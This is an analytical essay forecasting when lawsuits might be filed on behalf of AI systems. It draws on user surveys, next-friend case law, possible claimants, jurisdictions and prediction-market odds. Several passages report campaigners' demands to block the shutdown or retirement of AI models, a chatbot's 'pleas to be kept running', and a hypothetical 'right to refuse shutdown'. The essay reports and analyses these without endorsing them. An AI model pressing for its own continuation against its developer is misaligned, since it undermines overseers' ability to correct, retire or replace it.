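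Heavy users of AI are much more likely than other users to think that it cares about them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports on a May 2026 YouGov survey of 4,031 American adults who use the internet. Of these, 27% used AI for emotional or social purposes, often through a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. YouGov questioned 1,000 of these companion users in detail.

Among them, 36% agreed that AI "cares about my well-being" and 35% disagreed. Agreement rose from 12% of light users to 29% of moderate users and 53% of heavy users. Long conversations may persuade people that a chatbot cares, or people who already feel cared for may come back more often. Other differences between users may also play a part, since agreement was 45% among adults under 45 but 19% among older ones, and it was higher among people with weak social connections. A study that randomly assigned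 people to use a companion for several months would be better evidence of cause.

The AIMS results are equally hard to interpret. People with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it. Yet the Prolific sample showed less concern than the national sample, even though more of its members had held a conversation with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). If exposure does increase concern, other differences between the two samples outweighed that effect.

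Many people also rely on AI without believing that it cares. In Rainie and Husser's survey, half of companion users found AI very or moderately helpful for talking about their mental health, and 71% said it gave them good advice, about twice the share who said it cared about them. Many of these users already use a chatbot for something like therapy, which most of the public in 2024 thought would require subjective experience, but they do not appear to have concluded that it has feelings for them.

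Party affiliation seems to matter less among users of AI companions than in state legislatures. Republican users were at least as likely as Democratic users to say that AI cared about them (41% versus 36%). If AI companions become more common, some Republican legislators who support exclusion laws may hear objections from their own voters.

### Does public opinion predict lawsuits?

Belief in machine minds has led to very few lawsuits so far. If 17% of American adults think sentient AI exists, more than 40 million people hold that belief, but the clearest example of a direct claim is still the one Seth Brunell filed in Vermont. A new poll putting the figure at 25% would therefore be little reason to expect a petition from lawyers much sooner. One determined person can file a claim, and a serious petition needs only a few lawyers and someone to pay them. The money may be available, since *Digital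 minds in 2025* notes that the foundation Good Ventures appeared open to supporting work on the subject, though funding research is a smaller commitment than funding years of litigation.

People's attachment to AI is probably a better guide to who will sue than their beliefs about whether it can feel. In the 2026 survey, 24% of companion users, or about 6% of American adults who use the internet, said they would miss AI "a lot" if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Among heavy users, 44% said so. These people could suffer a loss when a company retires a model, whether or not they think it can feel anything, so any lawsuits they bring may well be indirect claims.

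Legislation depends more on majorities, and public opinion currently favours restrictions on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Neither question was about rights, but a politician who proposed a right to refuse shutdown would have to reassure those voters. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a bill presented as a limit on what companies may do to their systems might be more popular than one presented as a benefit to machines.

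Public opinion is an imperfect predictor even of legislation. A well-organised interest group can get a statute passed before the public has formed a view, as the farming industry's role in Idaho's exclusion law shows.

Judges are further removed from public opinion, as the answers that Martínez and Winter collected about other non-humans make clear.

| Group | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue in some cases | What has happened in American courts |
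|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 48 | 54% | 67% | They are legal persons and have many constitutional rights |
| The environment | 85 | 54% | 61% | The Colorado River's lawyer withdrew its case, and a judge struck down Lake Erie's rights |
| Animals | 73 | 48% | 48% | The Nonhuman Rights Project has not won a habeas case |
| Sentient AI | 50 | 33% | 35% | Brunell's motions for AI entities failed for lack of standing |

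Corporations have by far the strongest legal position of the four, but respondents wanted the law to protect them least. Almost half did not accept that any corporation is a person, although American corporations have been legal persons for more than two centuries. Corporations gained their rights through repeated litigation over money and did not need the public to agree.

The public sympathized much more with animals than with sentient AI, but that did not help the Nonhuman Rights Project. Its petitions mostly failed because courts reserve habeas corpus for human beings. Martínez and Winter did not ask about zoos or habeas corpus, and support for moving a specific elephant to a sanctuary might well be higher than 48%, which would widen the gap between public opinion and court outcomes. A lawyer for an AI system would face the same legal rule with less public support and a client whose ability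 to suffer is much more doubtful.

Lawyers' opinions are probably more relevant to a ruling than the public's. Martínez and Winter cite a survey of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, in which just over 6% thought that any artificially intelligent beings counted as persons under the law. This suggests that a judge would be very unlikely to recognise an AI system as a person under current law. In another survey, of law professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting sentient AI sue, assuming it existed. An advocate could therefore probably find enough academic support for a respectable petition, with law professors writing briefs in its favour as some did for Happy the elephant.

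## Who would bring a case, where, and on what trigger?

Even with law professors' support, a petition for an AI system needs someone willing to file it. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, said he had introduced it to a lawyer and that it "chose to retain his services" (Fortune, 2022). Lemoine said Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began to make filings. Google denied this. Lemoine said the lawyer then backed off for fear of being disbarred. Fear of professional penalties also ended the Colorado River case.

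### Groups that speak for AI systems

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) is a small campaign group that presents itself as partly AI-led. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, started it in December 2024 after conversations with a ChatGPT character called Maya, according to eWeek's *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*. Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports that the group claimed to consist of three humans and seven AIs. Stanford CodeX's directory entry, *United Foundation for AI Rights*, lists a Houston headquarters but no funding.

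UFAIR has so far campaigned through publicity. Its *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025) asks developers to publish their policies on deleting named AI characters, have a panel review any reset or shutdown, and support a public registry of AI characters that have taken part in published advocacy. The notice quotes Maya as saying "This is not a demand for personhood" and doesn't threaten a lawsuit. But a lawyer could turn these demands into a request for a preservation order, which is roughly what Seth Brunell wanted in Vermont.

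The Artificial Intelligence Law Agency comes closer to announcing litigation. Its website lists "precedent setting" among its aims, invites lawyers to join and asks for donations. This is weak evidence that a case is coming, since anyone can put up such a page without a client or a budget.

The organisations with more expertise mostly do research. The Sentience Institute, founded in 2017, surveys the public. Eleos AI Research, founded in 2024, studies whether AI systems could have welfare, and PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, works on machine consciousness. Tony Rost, who criticised exclusion laws in The Regulatory Review, directs The Harder Problem. These groups could provide expert witnesses or supporting briefs, as primatologists did for the chimpanzees, without bringing a case themselves.

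Many specialists would probably advise against a lawsuit now. Of 29 experts on policy for digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) interviewed between February and April 2026, almost all opposed legislating at this stage. They generally agreed that current AI systems should not have rights, and many warned that public campaigning could backfire. A test case would carry the same risk, as rights-of-nature campaigns in Ohio and Florida showed. However, the experts cannot stop someone else from filing, and a badly prepared case could set the first precedent.

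### Users, developers and AI agents

| Possible claimant | What it would want | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Most likely form of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | Limits on deleting AI characters | Motivation | Little known funding, and no close link to most systems | A petition when a developer retires a model |
| Research body | Better evidence and policy | Expertise | Many experts prefer to wait | A brief in somebody else's case |
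| Attached user | To keep a companion | A long relationship with it | Usually has no lawyer | An emergency motion or a contract claim |
| Developer | Freedom to run and sell its product | Money and lawyers | Would have to respect any rights its systems gained | A free-speech claim of its own |
| AI agent | Whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue | Can draft papers cheaply | Needs a human to file and appear | A complaint that a person submits for it |

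Users who are attached to a chatbot seem the most likely to file first. They would normally have an indirect claim based on their own loss, but a judge might never hear it, because OpenAI's terms of use send most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration. Users therefore have a practical reason to bring a direct claim on the chatbot's behalf and argue that it never agreed to those terms, even though a direct claim is much weaker in law.

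A developer that wanted to protect its own model could do so through company policy, without going to court. A staged lawsuit that the developer secretly hoped to lose would also have trouble in federal court, where judges hear only genuine disputes.

An AI agent could write a complaint but would need human help to pursue it. Federal rules require a lawyer's signature or, if a party has no lawyer, the party's own. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the Supreme Court noted that artificial entities can appear only through a lawyer and held that only human beings can have the filing fee waived. Even an AI system with company-style personhood would therefore have to hire a lawyer and pay the fee. Anyone resolving a forecasting question about whether an AI "sued" should check who signed the complaint.

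### The opponents

Opponents of AI rights have more money and political support than supporters do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, opposes AI personhood in its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, and one of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, wrote *The Rights Monster* with Erik Hoel. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft dismisses claims of AI consciousness and warns of psychological harm to people who see software as human, according to Inside Telecom's *When AI Speaks Back and Demands Rights*. A petitioner who sued Microsoft would probably not get the kind of cooperation from the company that helped Cecilia the chimpanzee leave her zoo.

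Some opponents want to protect the status of human beings, whatever AI systems turn out to be. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's exclusion law, as saying that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". She also feared confusion from "giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations". New evidence about machine consciousness would not answer her objection about where rights come from, so opponents like her would probably resist a claim however strong its scientific support.

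Lawyers on this side already have a lot of experience suing AI companies. The Tech Justice Law Project co-filed the first lawsuits against Character.AI, and the nonprofits behind the catastrophic-risk suit reported by CBS News have sued several developers at once. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, including Idaho's, announced coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Attorneys general usually defend their states' laws in court, so an office that is suing OpenAI for harming people could also end up opposing a petition to protect the company's chatbot.

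### Who could pass the next-friend test?

The leading American case on next friends is *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Simmons, sentenced to death in Arkansas for killing 16 people, refused to appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried to appeal for him as his next friend. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Whitmore could not, because Simmons was competent and had made his own choice.

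The Fourth Circuit's *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2002) quotes the test from that case. A next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear, for example because of mental incompetence or lack of access to the court, and must be "truly dedicated" to that party's best interests. The Supreme Court mentioned a suggested third condition, a significant relationship with the party, but did not clearly adopt it.

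To show **incapacity**, a chatbot's lawyer would do better to stress its lack of access to the courts than any mental incapacity, since a chatbot can discuss its case more fluently than many human litigants. Simmons's case also suggests a defence. If OpenAI asked a model whether it objected to retirement and the model answered no, a judge who accepted that answer as a competent choice would have no need for a next friend. If the judge instead rejected the answer as a product of training, the same suspicion would have to apply to a chatbot's pleas to be kept running.

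**Dedication** is harder to judge when no one knows what the party's interests are. A user may want an AI companion back for their own comfort, and a campaign group may want a precedent. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the macaque copyright case, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier warning that even a high-minded next friend may turn the real party into "a pawn". The court also ordered the losing side to pay legal fees for the appeal, which should worry any group planning a case mainly for publicity.

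**A significant relationship** with the person represented matters more in some courts than in others. The military held Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, as an enemy combatant. A public defender and a private citizen from New Jersey each tried to sue for him, but neither had met him, and his father was willing to sue. The Fourth Circuit dismissed both petitions. It left open what should happen to someone with no significant relationships.

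Other courts are more flexible. In June 2025 the Second Circuit held in *Doe v. Hochul* that a significant relationship is relevant but not always necessary, particularly when the party has no relative or friend to help. It cited a First Circuit decision allowing a doctor to sue on behalf of foster children he had never met. The same reasoning might help an AI system that nobody had befriended, although the Second Circuit said judges should be sceptical of a next friend with little or no connection to the party.

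Naruto's case shows that the person best placed to sue on an AI system's behalf would be someone with a close relationship to it. PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. Antje Engelhardt, the other next friend, had studied macaques in the area for over a decade and had reportedly known Naruto since his birth, but she withdrew during the appeal. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents to Engelhardt are a user with years of conversations, a researcher who has studied one model closely, or an employee like Lemoine. UFAIR, like PETA, would lack such a relationship with most systems, but Samadi could point to a long one with Maya.

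None of them could overcome the most basic objection, which is that federal rules provide next friends for "a minor or an incompetent person". The Ninth Circuit refused to extend this to animals without permission from Congress, and *Can Ai Sue in Federal Court?* discusses the ruling as a guide to AI claims. A judge could therefore reject even an ideal next friend in a short opinion. Some state courts have looser rules, as New York's do for habeas petitions.

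### Which copy is the party?

A popular model may have millions of conversations running at once, and a petitioner has to identify which entity the developer is harming. In *Doe v. Hochul*, a social worker sued on behalf of all viable fetuses in New York to challenge the state's abortion law. The Second Circuit dismissed her claims because she had not described even one fetus. The court did not require a real name, but it did require enough detail to show who faced what harm, and it left open whether a fetus is a person under the Constitution. A petition for "all copies of GPT-4o" would give a judge the same way to avoid the question of AI personhood.

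A petitioner could choose from at least four candidates.

| Candidate | How to identify it | Who is closest to it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | By model name and version | The developer | The stored files do nothing by themselves, and retirement need not delete them |
| One running copy | By a particular session on a server | The user in that session | It may end within minutes, often because the user closes the window |
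| A character | By its name, chat history and saved memories | A long-term user | It may be able to continue on another model |
| An agent with its own accounts | By its records and its assigned job | Its owner or operator | The owner may be the one who wants to shut it down |

Philosophers disagree about which, if any, of the model, its characters and its running copies could have experiences. A judge could recognize that their interests might conflict without settling that question. For example, an update might improve the model but erase a character. A user who claimed to protect running copies would also have ended thousands of them by closing the app.

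People become attached to AI characters, but a name is a poor way to identify one. Brunell listed an entity called Lyra in his motions in March 2026. Five months earlier, UFAIR had included a Lyra among the AI characters it wanted to protect. These could be the same character or two unrelated ones, perhaps sharing a name because chatbots often choose it. If two people each claimed to speak for Lyra and asked for different things, a judge would have no birth certificate or body to identify the character by.

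An agent with a continuous memory, its own accounts and a record of its work would be the easiest to identify as a party to a case. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, is easier to describe to a court than a companion whose personality emerges in private chats. But users form fewer attachments to an agent that orders stock, so the AI systems that are easiest to identify may not be the ones people most want to save.

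A claim brought for a running copy of an AI system might survive even if the copy existed only briefly. In *Doe v. Hochul*, the court accepted that, because pregnancy is so brief, a proposed class action can continue after the named party's own interest has ended. A lawyer could make a similar argument for a running copy, but would first have to persuade the judge that the copy could be a party.

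### Cheaper court papers

Filing a lawsuit has become much easier for people without lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those from prisoners. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers.

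Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. The software flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Self-representation grew most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. A complaint like Brunell's resembles the civil rights and consumer credit cases, because most of it would describe a chatbot and the harm its developer is about to do. A petition with expert testimony, backed by lawyers ready to appeal, is closer to a patent or securities case.

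It is uncertain how much of the growth AI caused, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and suggests rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement as other causes. It also criticises the detection software because the benchmark cited in the study had not tested it on legal text. These are fair objections to a causal claim, but they matter less for predicting filings about AI. Whatever caused the overall rise, a person who already believes a chatbot has an inner life can now get a complaint written in minutes.

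The remaining costs are small. A federal filing fee is $405, about twice the median in state courts, according to Shah and Levy. If one in 10,000 of the cases without lawyers in 2025 had been brought for an AI system's own sake, there would have been about four that year. That rate is hypothetical, but even a very rare belief could produce regular filings.

Easier filing has not made these cases easy to win. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, and concluded that better access does not necessarily lead to success. People suing on behalf of an AI system face a further problem because federal courts generally do not let non-lawyers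 represent someone else, even their own child. Easier drafting should therefore hasten the first filings much more than the first reasoned ruling.

A pending case could make drafting harder again. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI in Illinois over legal work that ChatGPT allegedly did for Graciela Dela Torre, who wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes it as among the first cases about whether a chatbot's legal drafting is the unlicensed practice of law. If OpenAI lost, developers might stop their chatbots from writing complaints. Determined users could still run models on their own computers.

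### What would set off a case?

The retirement of a popular model is the most likely trigger for an early filing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, attached users protested, and the company restored access for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Brunell filed his motions less than three weeks later, though they concerned changes to four entities and the timing may be a coincidence. UFAIR had a more direct stake, since Maya ran on GPT-4o, but it appears not to have sued, which is some evidence that even committed campaigners do not sue right away.

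A model's retirement solves two problems for a petitioner. The developer announces a date, so the alleged harm is imminent, and the developer carries out the retirement, so there's no doubt who would cause the harm. *Doe v. Hochul* failed partly on causation. When the plaintiffs later described one particular fetus, the court said the danger they alleged came from the mother's violent former partner, not from the abortion law. A developer can weaken a petition by keeping the model's weights, because the harm would then be reversible. Anthropic has promised to do this for its publicly released models.

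A court order against a developer could also trigger a case. The eight attorneys general are suing over alleged harm to people, and a settlement or judgment might require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT talks to its users. Users who liked the old behaviour could ask the court to hear them. Their claims would mostly be indirect, but someone would probably also argue that the change destroys a being who deserves protection. Human safety would then conflict directly with an AI system's supposed interests, which is not usually the case when a developer retires an old model.

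Lawyers are more likely to respond to new evidence or a useful precedent. Anthropic's 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 reported consistent preferences and apparent distress at harmful requests. It did not conclude that the model had experiences, but a petitioner could quote it as evidence from the developer. A stronger finding, or an employee's leaked account of one, would give lawyers evidence besides a chatbot's own pleas. A win for the elephants in Hawaii would be the most useful legal trigger and could come at any time.

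### Where would they file?

In the United States, state courts look more promising than federal ones for a direct claim. The Constitution's limits on standing bind only federal judges, and a next friend for an AI system would also need legislation from Congress to sue in federal court. California is the obvious choice among the states because most leading developers are based there, and Hawaii would become attractive if the elephants won their case. New York, Colorado and Pennsylvania are unattractive because of earlier habeas rulings, and Utah and Idaho because of laws excluding AI from personhood. A user without a lawyer will usually file close to home, as Brunell seems to have done, without comparing precedents.

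Several other countries make it easier to sue on someone else's behalf. Article 43 of Argentina's constitution lets anyone file a habeas petition for a detained person, so a petitioner would not need to prove a significant relationship with the detainee. Lawyers for Cecilia, a chimpanzee, have already won a habeas petition there. India's courts accept public-interest cases from people who have suffered no injury, and they have treated idols as legal persons for a century. Ecuador lets anyone sue on behalf of nature, but a lawyer would struggle to argue that a language model is part of nature.

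Colombia could produce a ruling fastest. Article 86 of its constitution gives a judge ten days to decide a *tutela*, the type of petition that led to the Atrato River ruling. People may file one against a private company only in certain situations, such as when they are defenceless against it. The petition must also concern fundamental rights, which an AI system does not have under current law. A judge would most likely refuse the petition for that reason, but a written refusal that gave the reason would count as a reasoned ruling.

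A win in a foreign court would be harder to enforce. The Atrato River's guardians have struggled to control miners inside Colombia, and a judge in Medellín or Mendoza would have even less power over servers in the United States. A developer with few local assets might appeal and keep the model switched off in the meantime.

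## What dates and odds have forecasters given?

Most published forecasts are about when AI systems will win rights, which is likely to happen long after the first filings, if at all. One betting market was about a filing alone, and another is about the US Supreme Court agreeing to hear a case. There seem to be no public forecasts of when lawyers will bring a prepared petition for an AI system, when a judge will first give a reasoned ruling on one, or when a court will block a shutdown. The existing forecasts often come from a handful of people, and several contradict one another.

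### Odds on rights and personhood

The forecast with the most participants is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates. Its question *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse anywhere* covers the United States up to 2035. In December 2024 the combined estimate of 213 forecasters was 22%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 12% to 35%. By November 2025 the figure on Metaculus was 15%, apparently from about 1,300 forecasters. People may have changed their minds, or the newcomers may have been more sceptical. Even 15% is probably too high for personhood alone, because a state law against abusing robots would also count. Such a law need not make robots legal persons, just as animal cruelty laws need not make animals legal persons.

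Manifold's users bet mana, a play currency, and the price of a "Yes" share serves as a probability. The site has more questions about AI rights than Metaculus does, but far fewer people bet on each one. Its questions about animals attract similarly few people. In May 2026, 12 traders on *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 27%.

Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* shows a date of 17 August 2041. This appears to be an average, which a small chance of a much later date can push back. Traders put 10% on the 2020s and 45% on the 2030s, so the median falls in the late 2030s. The Court would only have to accept a case that directly raises AI personhood or property ownership, even if the AI system later lost. Six traders had bet a total of 222 mana, less than a quarter of the 1,000 that each new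 user receives.

A Manifold market covers when a US court will first rule that an AI is legally a person, which is a separate question from when the issue will be litigated. Its expected date was 2053 in April 2025, when it had 15 traders, and 2050 by May 2026. A ruling by any US court counts, even if a higher court overturns it a week later. The ruling can grant the kind of personhood companies have. A new category of "AI person" would count only if it came with most of the rights that other legal persons have, such as making contracts, suing and owning property.

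Two more markets are about property. Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* requires a federal statute, treaty, regulation or nationally binding court ruling. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* has a deadline ten years later and also accepts state laws and state court rulings, however limited the right. Delaware's proposed AIC should not count in either market, because the first excludes state law and the second excludes companies that use AI.

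| Event | Site | People | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI or protection from abuse, anywhere in the US, before 2035 | Metaculus | About 1,300 | 15% (November 2025) |
| The same event | Manifold | – | 36% (May 2026) |
| Any government legally recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights, before 2029 | Manifold | – | 35% (May 2026) |
| Any country grants an AI legal personhood, by the end of 2030 | Manifold | – | 22% (May 2026) |
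| Any country grants rights to a new kind of nonhuman entity, before the end of 2040 | Manifold | – | 54% (May 2026) |
| Any country recognises AIs or robots as nonhuman persons with rights, before the end of 2055 | Manifold | – | 58% (May 2026) |
| Federal law recognises AI property rights, before 2040 | Manifold | 5 | 38% (May 2026) |
| Some AIs can own property in the US, before 2050 | Manifold | 25 | 30% (September 2025) |
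| US Supreme Court takes a case on AI personhood | Manifold | 6 | Average date August 2041 (May 2026) |
| A US court rules that an AI is a person | Manifold | 15 | Expected date 2050 (May 2026) |

Traders give the highest odds to legal protection from mistreatment. In May 2025, 21 traders on Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty* put the chance of such a law in the United States before 2050 at 73%, and it was still 73% a year later. This fits the surveys in which Americans were more willing to protect a sentient AI than to give it freedom or civil rights.

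### Prices that cannot all be right

In the two property markets, traders put the chance of federal recognition before 2040 at 38% and the chance of recognition somewhere in the United States before 2050 at 30%. These odds are inconsistent, because almost anything that would count as the first event would also count as the second, so the second must be at least as likely.

In a busy market, somebody would profit from the mistake by buying a "Yes" share in the broader market for 30 and a "No" share in the federal one for 62, a total of 92. The "Yes" share would pay 100 if federal law recognised AI property rights before 2040, and the "No" share would pay 100 if it did not. Either way the trader would make at least 8, but might have to wait until January 2040 to get it. Wrong prices can last for years because traders have little reason to correct them for a small amount of play money.

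The 30% estimate came from five times as many traders as the 38% estimate, so it is the better starting point. If it is right, the chance of federal recognition before 2040 must be well below 30%, because a higher authority would have to act ten years sooner.

The 30% is also hard to reconcile with the expected date of 2050 for a court ruling that an AI is a person. Under that market's rules, such a ruling would nearly always include some right to own property. An average date does not give the odds for any one year, but traders who expected the ruling around 2050 should have put the chance of a property right by then closer to 50%.

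The odds on recognition by any government in the world have a similar problem. Traders gave 35% to recognition before 2029, but only 22% to what looks like the same event with two more years to happen. Part of the gap may come from the wording. The first market's phrase, "legally recognized" as a "person" deserving "some rights", could cover a publicity gesture like Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot, while the second market's grant of legal personhood sounds more demanding.

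Manifold's prices may also be too high for unlikely events in general. In May 2026, its traders put a 4% chance on a non-human animal being able to vote somewhere in the United States by 2035. Anyone who thinks this absurd would have to tie up 96 mana for almost nine years to gain 4 by betting against it. The same problem affects every long-range question about AI rights on Manifold. Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up anything to give a low number, which is one reason to trust the 15% on Metaculus more than the 36% on Manifold for the same event.

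The Supreme Court market also looks too confident. Its traders gave a 97% chance that the Court would take such a case before 2060, leaving only 3% for a later date or never. The Court can refuse almost any case. The justices often step in when lower courts disagree, but so far no American court has ruled in favour of an AI system's personhood.

### A market that could cause the event

On Polymarket, 1,372 traders bet with real money on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by the end of February 2026, according to Struct. Manifold's two property markets drew 5 and 25 traders. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that the price of "Yes" on Polymarket rose from 19 to 45 cents in one day, and that traders had noticed that someone could easily manipulate the result by filing a suit.

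The sums involved were small. Someone who bought 500 shares at 19 cents would have paid $95 and stood to gain $405, the fee for filing a federal lawsuit. Someone with a larger stake could have paid the fee, had a chatbot draft the complaint and still made a good profit, even if a judge dismissed the case the next day.

The price was therefore partly a forecast of what other bettors would do. It is weak evidence of how often people will sue for an AI system's sake when nobody is paying them to. Seth Brunell's motions in Vermont are better evidence, because he seems to have filed them out of concern for the four entities. A forecaster counting early filings should check whether a market was open at the time.

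### Three questions with answers

Forecasters have already been wrong about related questions, though in different directions. Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed with* (2022) was about the share who had supported legal rights for sentient AI. It was open for two weeks from 28 February 2022, and the median of 30 forecasts was 15%. The answer was 37%, well above even the top of the forecasters' middle range (25%).

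On Metaculus, 26 forecasters gave a 25% chance to *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood*. The question resolved "Yes", presumably because of the Parliament's nonbinding resolution of February 2017. Forecasters who doubted that the Parliament would make any robot a legal person lost points, even though they were right about the law.

In the third case the forecasters guessed too high. *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, by the Metaculus user Pablo (2019), asked what share of professional philosophers believed that future AI systems would be conscious. The combined forecast of 59 people was about 53%, and the result was 39%.

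Metaculus compares each forecast with a baseline that treats all outcomes as equally likely. The European forecast scored −142 and the AIMS forecast −20.5, so both did worse than the baseline. A steady 25% on the European question would have scored −100, so the combined forecast must have been below 25% for part of the time. Both combined forecasts still beat the average participant, so combining the estimates helped.

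These scores are still weak evidence of poor judgement. A single "Yes" is only twice as likely if the true chance was 50% as it is if the true chance was 25%, which is not enough to show that the forecasters were too low. If they had given 25% to 20 unrelated questions and ten had resolved "Yes", luck would be a poor explanation, because accurate forecasters would see ten or more only about one time in 70.

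The AIMS result is somewhat stronger evidence, because the forecasters' range was narrow and the answer was far outside it. But the survey had already taken place, so they were guessing an existing number rather than predicting an event. Metaculus had other questions on the same survey, but errors on those would not count as separate tests, because someone who misjudged the public's sympathy for AI on one question would probably have misjudged it on several.

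None of the three questions was about a court, and a forecaster who knows a great deal about public opinion may know very little about standing or next friends. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers the whole site and may not hold for a question with six traders that could stay open until 2060.

The market on animal personhood may provide the first relevant test. Its 27% estimate dates from May 2026, before Michigan's Supreme Court refused to hear the chimpanzees' case and Pennsylvania's appeals court ruled against the Pittsburgh elephants. A win for the elephants in Hawaii could settle the question early, but it could also lead to a dispute, because the Nonhuman Rights Project has asked only that the elephants be eligible for a hearing, which may not amount to recognition as persons. The market's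 rules exclude a similarly ambiguous 2021 ruling, in which an American court treated hippos in Colombia as "interested persons", but only because the hippos lived abroad.

### What 67 experts expect

The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey that collected estimates and written reasons from 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters and four people with no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity to be better or worse off was at least roughly equal to a human's.

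The median participant gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave a similar median estimate of 25% by 2034. But that survey did not require human-like welfare, which should have made its estimates higher. Since the 67 experts gave similar estimates under a stricter definition, they seem to have been more inclined than the AI researchers to expect digital minds.

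Caviola and Saad warn of this themselves, since they recruited through digital minds research groups and AI safety networks, where people who find the topic important are easy to find. The differences between groups support the warning. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15% among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are the participants whose main skill is estimating probabilities.

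Participants then imagined that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and described the world ten years after its creation.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| At least 10,000 digital minds persistently say they have good or bad experiences | 88% chance |
| At least 10,000 persistently demand legal protection from harm | 80% chance |
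| At least 10,000 persistently demand civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote | 70% chance |
| Citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% of citizens |
| Citizens who want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% of citizens |
| Citizens who want them to have civil rights as well | 30% of citizens |
| Their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% chance |

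All of these figures, including the 37.5% chance of a national political fight over AI rights, are conditional on digital minds existing. Multiplying that 37.5% by the 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040 gives about 15% for both events, and using the professional forecasters' 15% instead of the 40% gives about 6%. These rough calculations use medians and leave out fights over systems that are not conscious, which could start as soon as enough people believe they are. Participants disagreed widely about the political question, with the middle half of their answers spanning almost 59 percentage points.

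The high odds on demands for rights are for a low threshold of 10,000 digital minds. That would be a tiny fraction of the total if digital minds number in the millions, and one companion app could supply all 10,000. Caviola and Saad also left open how to count digital minds, so 10,000 copies of one model might meet the threshold because of a single decision about its training. Some participants expected developers to train their systems not to make such demands, to avoid regulators and public controversy.

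A lawyer also could not rely on an AI system's demands as proof that it has experiences. The median participant estimated that 14% of AI systems built for conversation would falsely claim to have experiences, and that 11.5% of real digital minds would falsely deny having them. A developer's lawyer could cite the first figure to challenge a chatbot's claim, and a petitioner could cite the second to explain why a chatbot had denied having experiences in court.

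Litigation might respond sooner to what a few prominent experts believe. *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (will_aldred, 2023) is a Metaculus question about the philosopher who directs Eleos AI Research. In November 2025, 28 forecasters put the chance at 61%. *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (will_aldred, 2023) is a companion question about one of the best-known philosophers of consciousness, and 18 forecasters put the chance at 57%. These odds are far above the 20% the experts gave to digital minds by 2030, partly because a system could be conscious without having anything like a human's capacity for welfare. If either philosopher stated that a particular model was conscious, a petitioner would have strong expert evidence, but not standing.

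## How can the precedents be turned into dates?

The histories of corporations, rivers and animals contain enough dates to estimate roughly when lawyers might first file a petition for an AI system and when a court might first give a reasoned ruling on one. Existing forecasts leave out both events. Several inputs have to be assumed, and the chance that a judge rules for the AI system affects the odds of a win in court much more than the others do.

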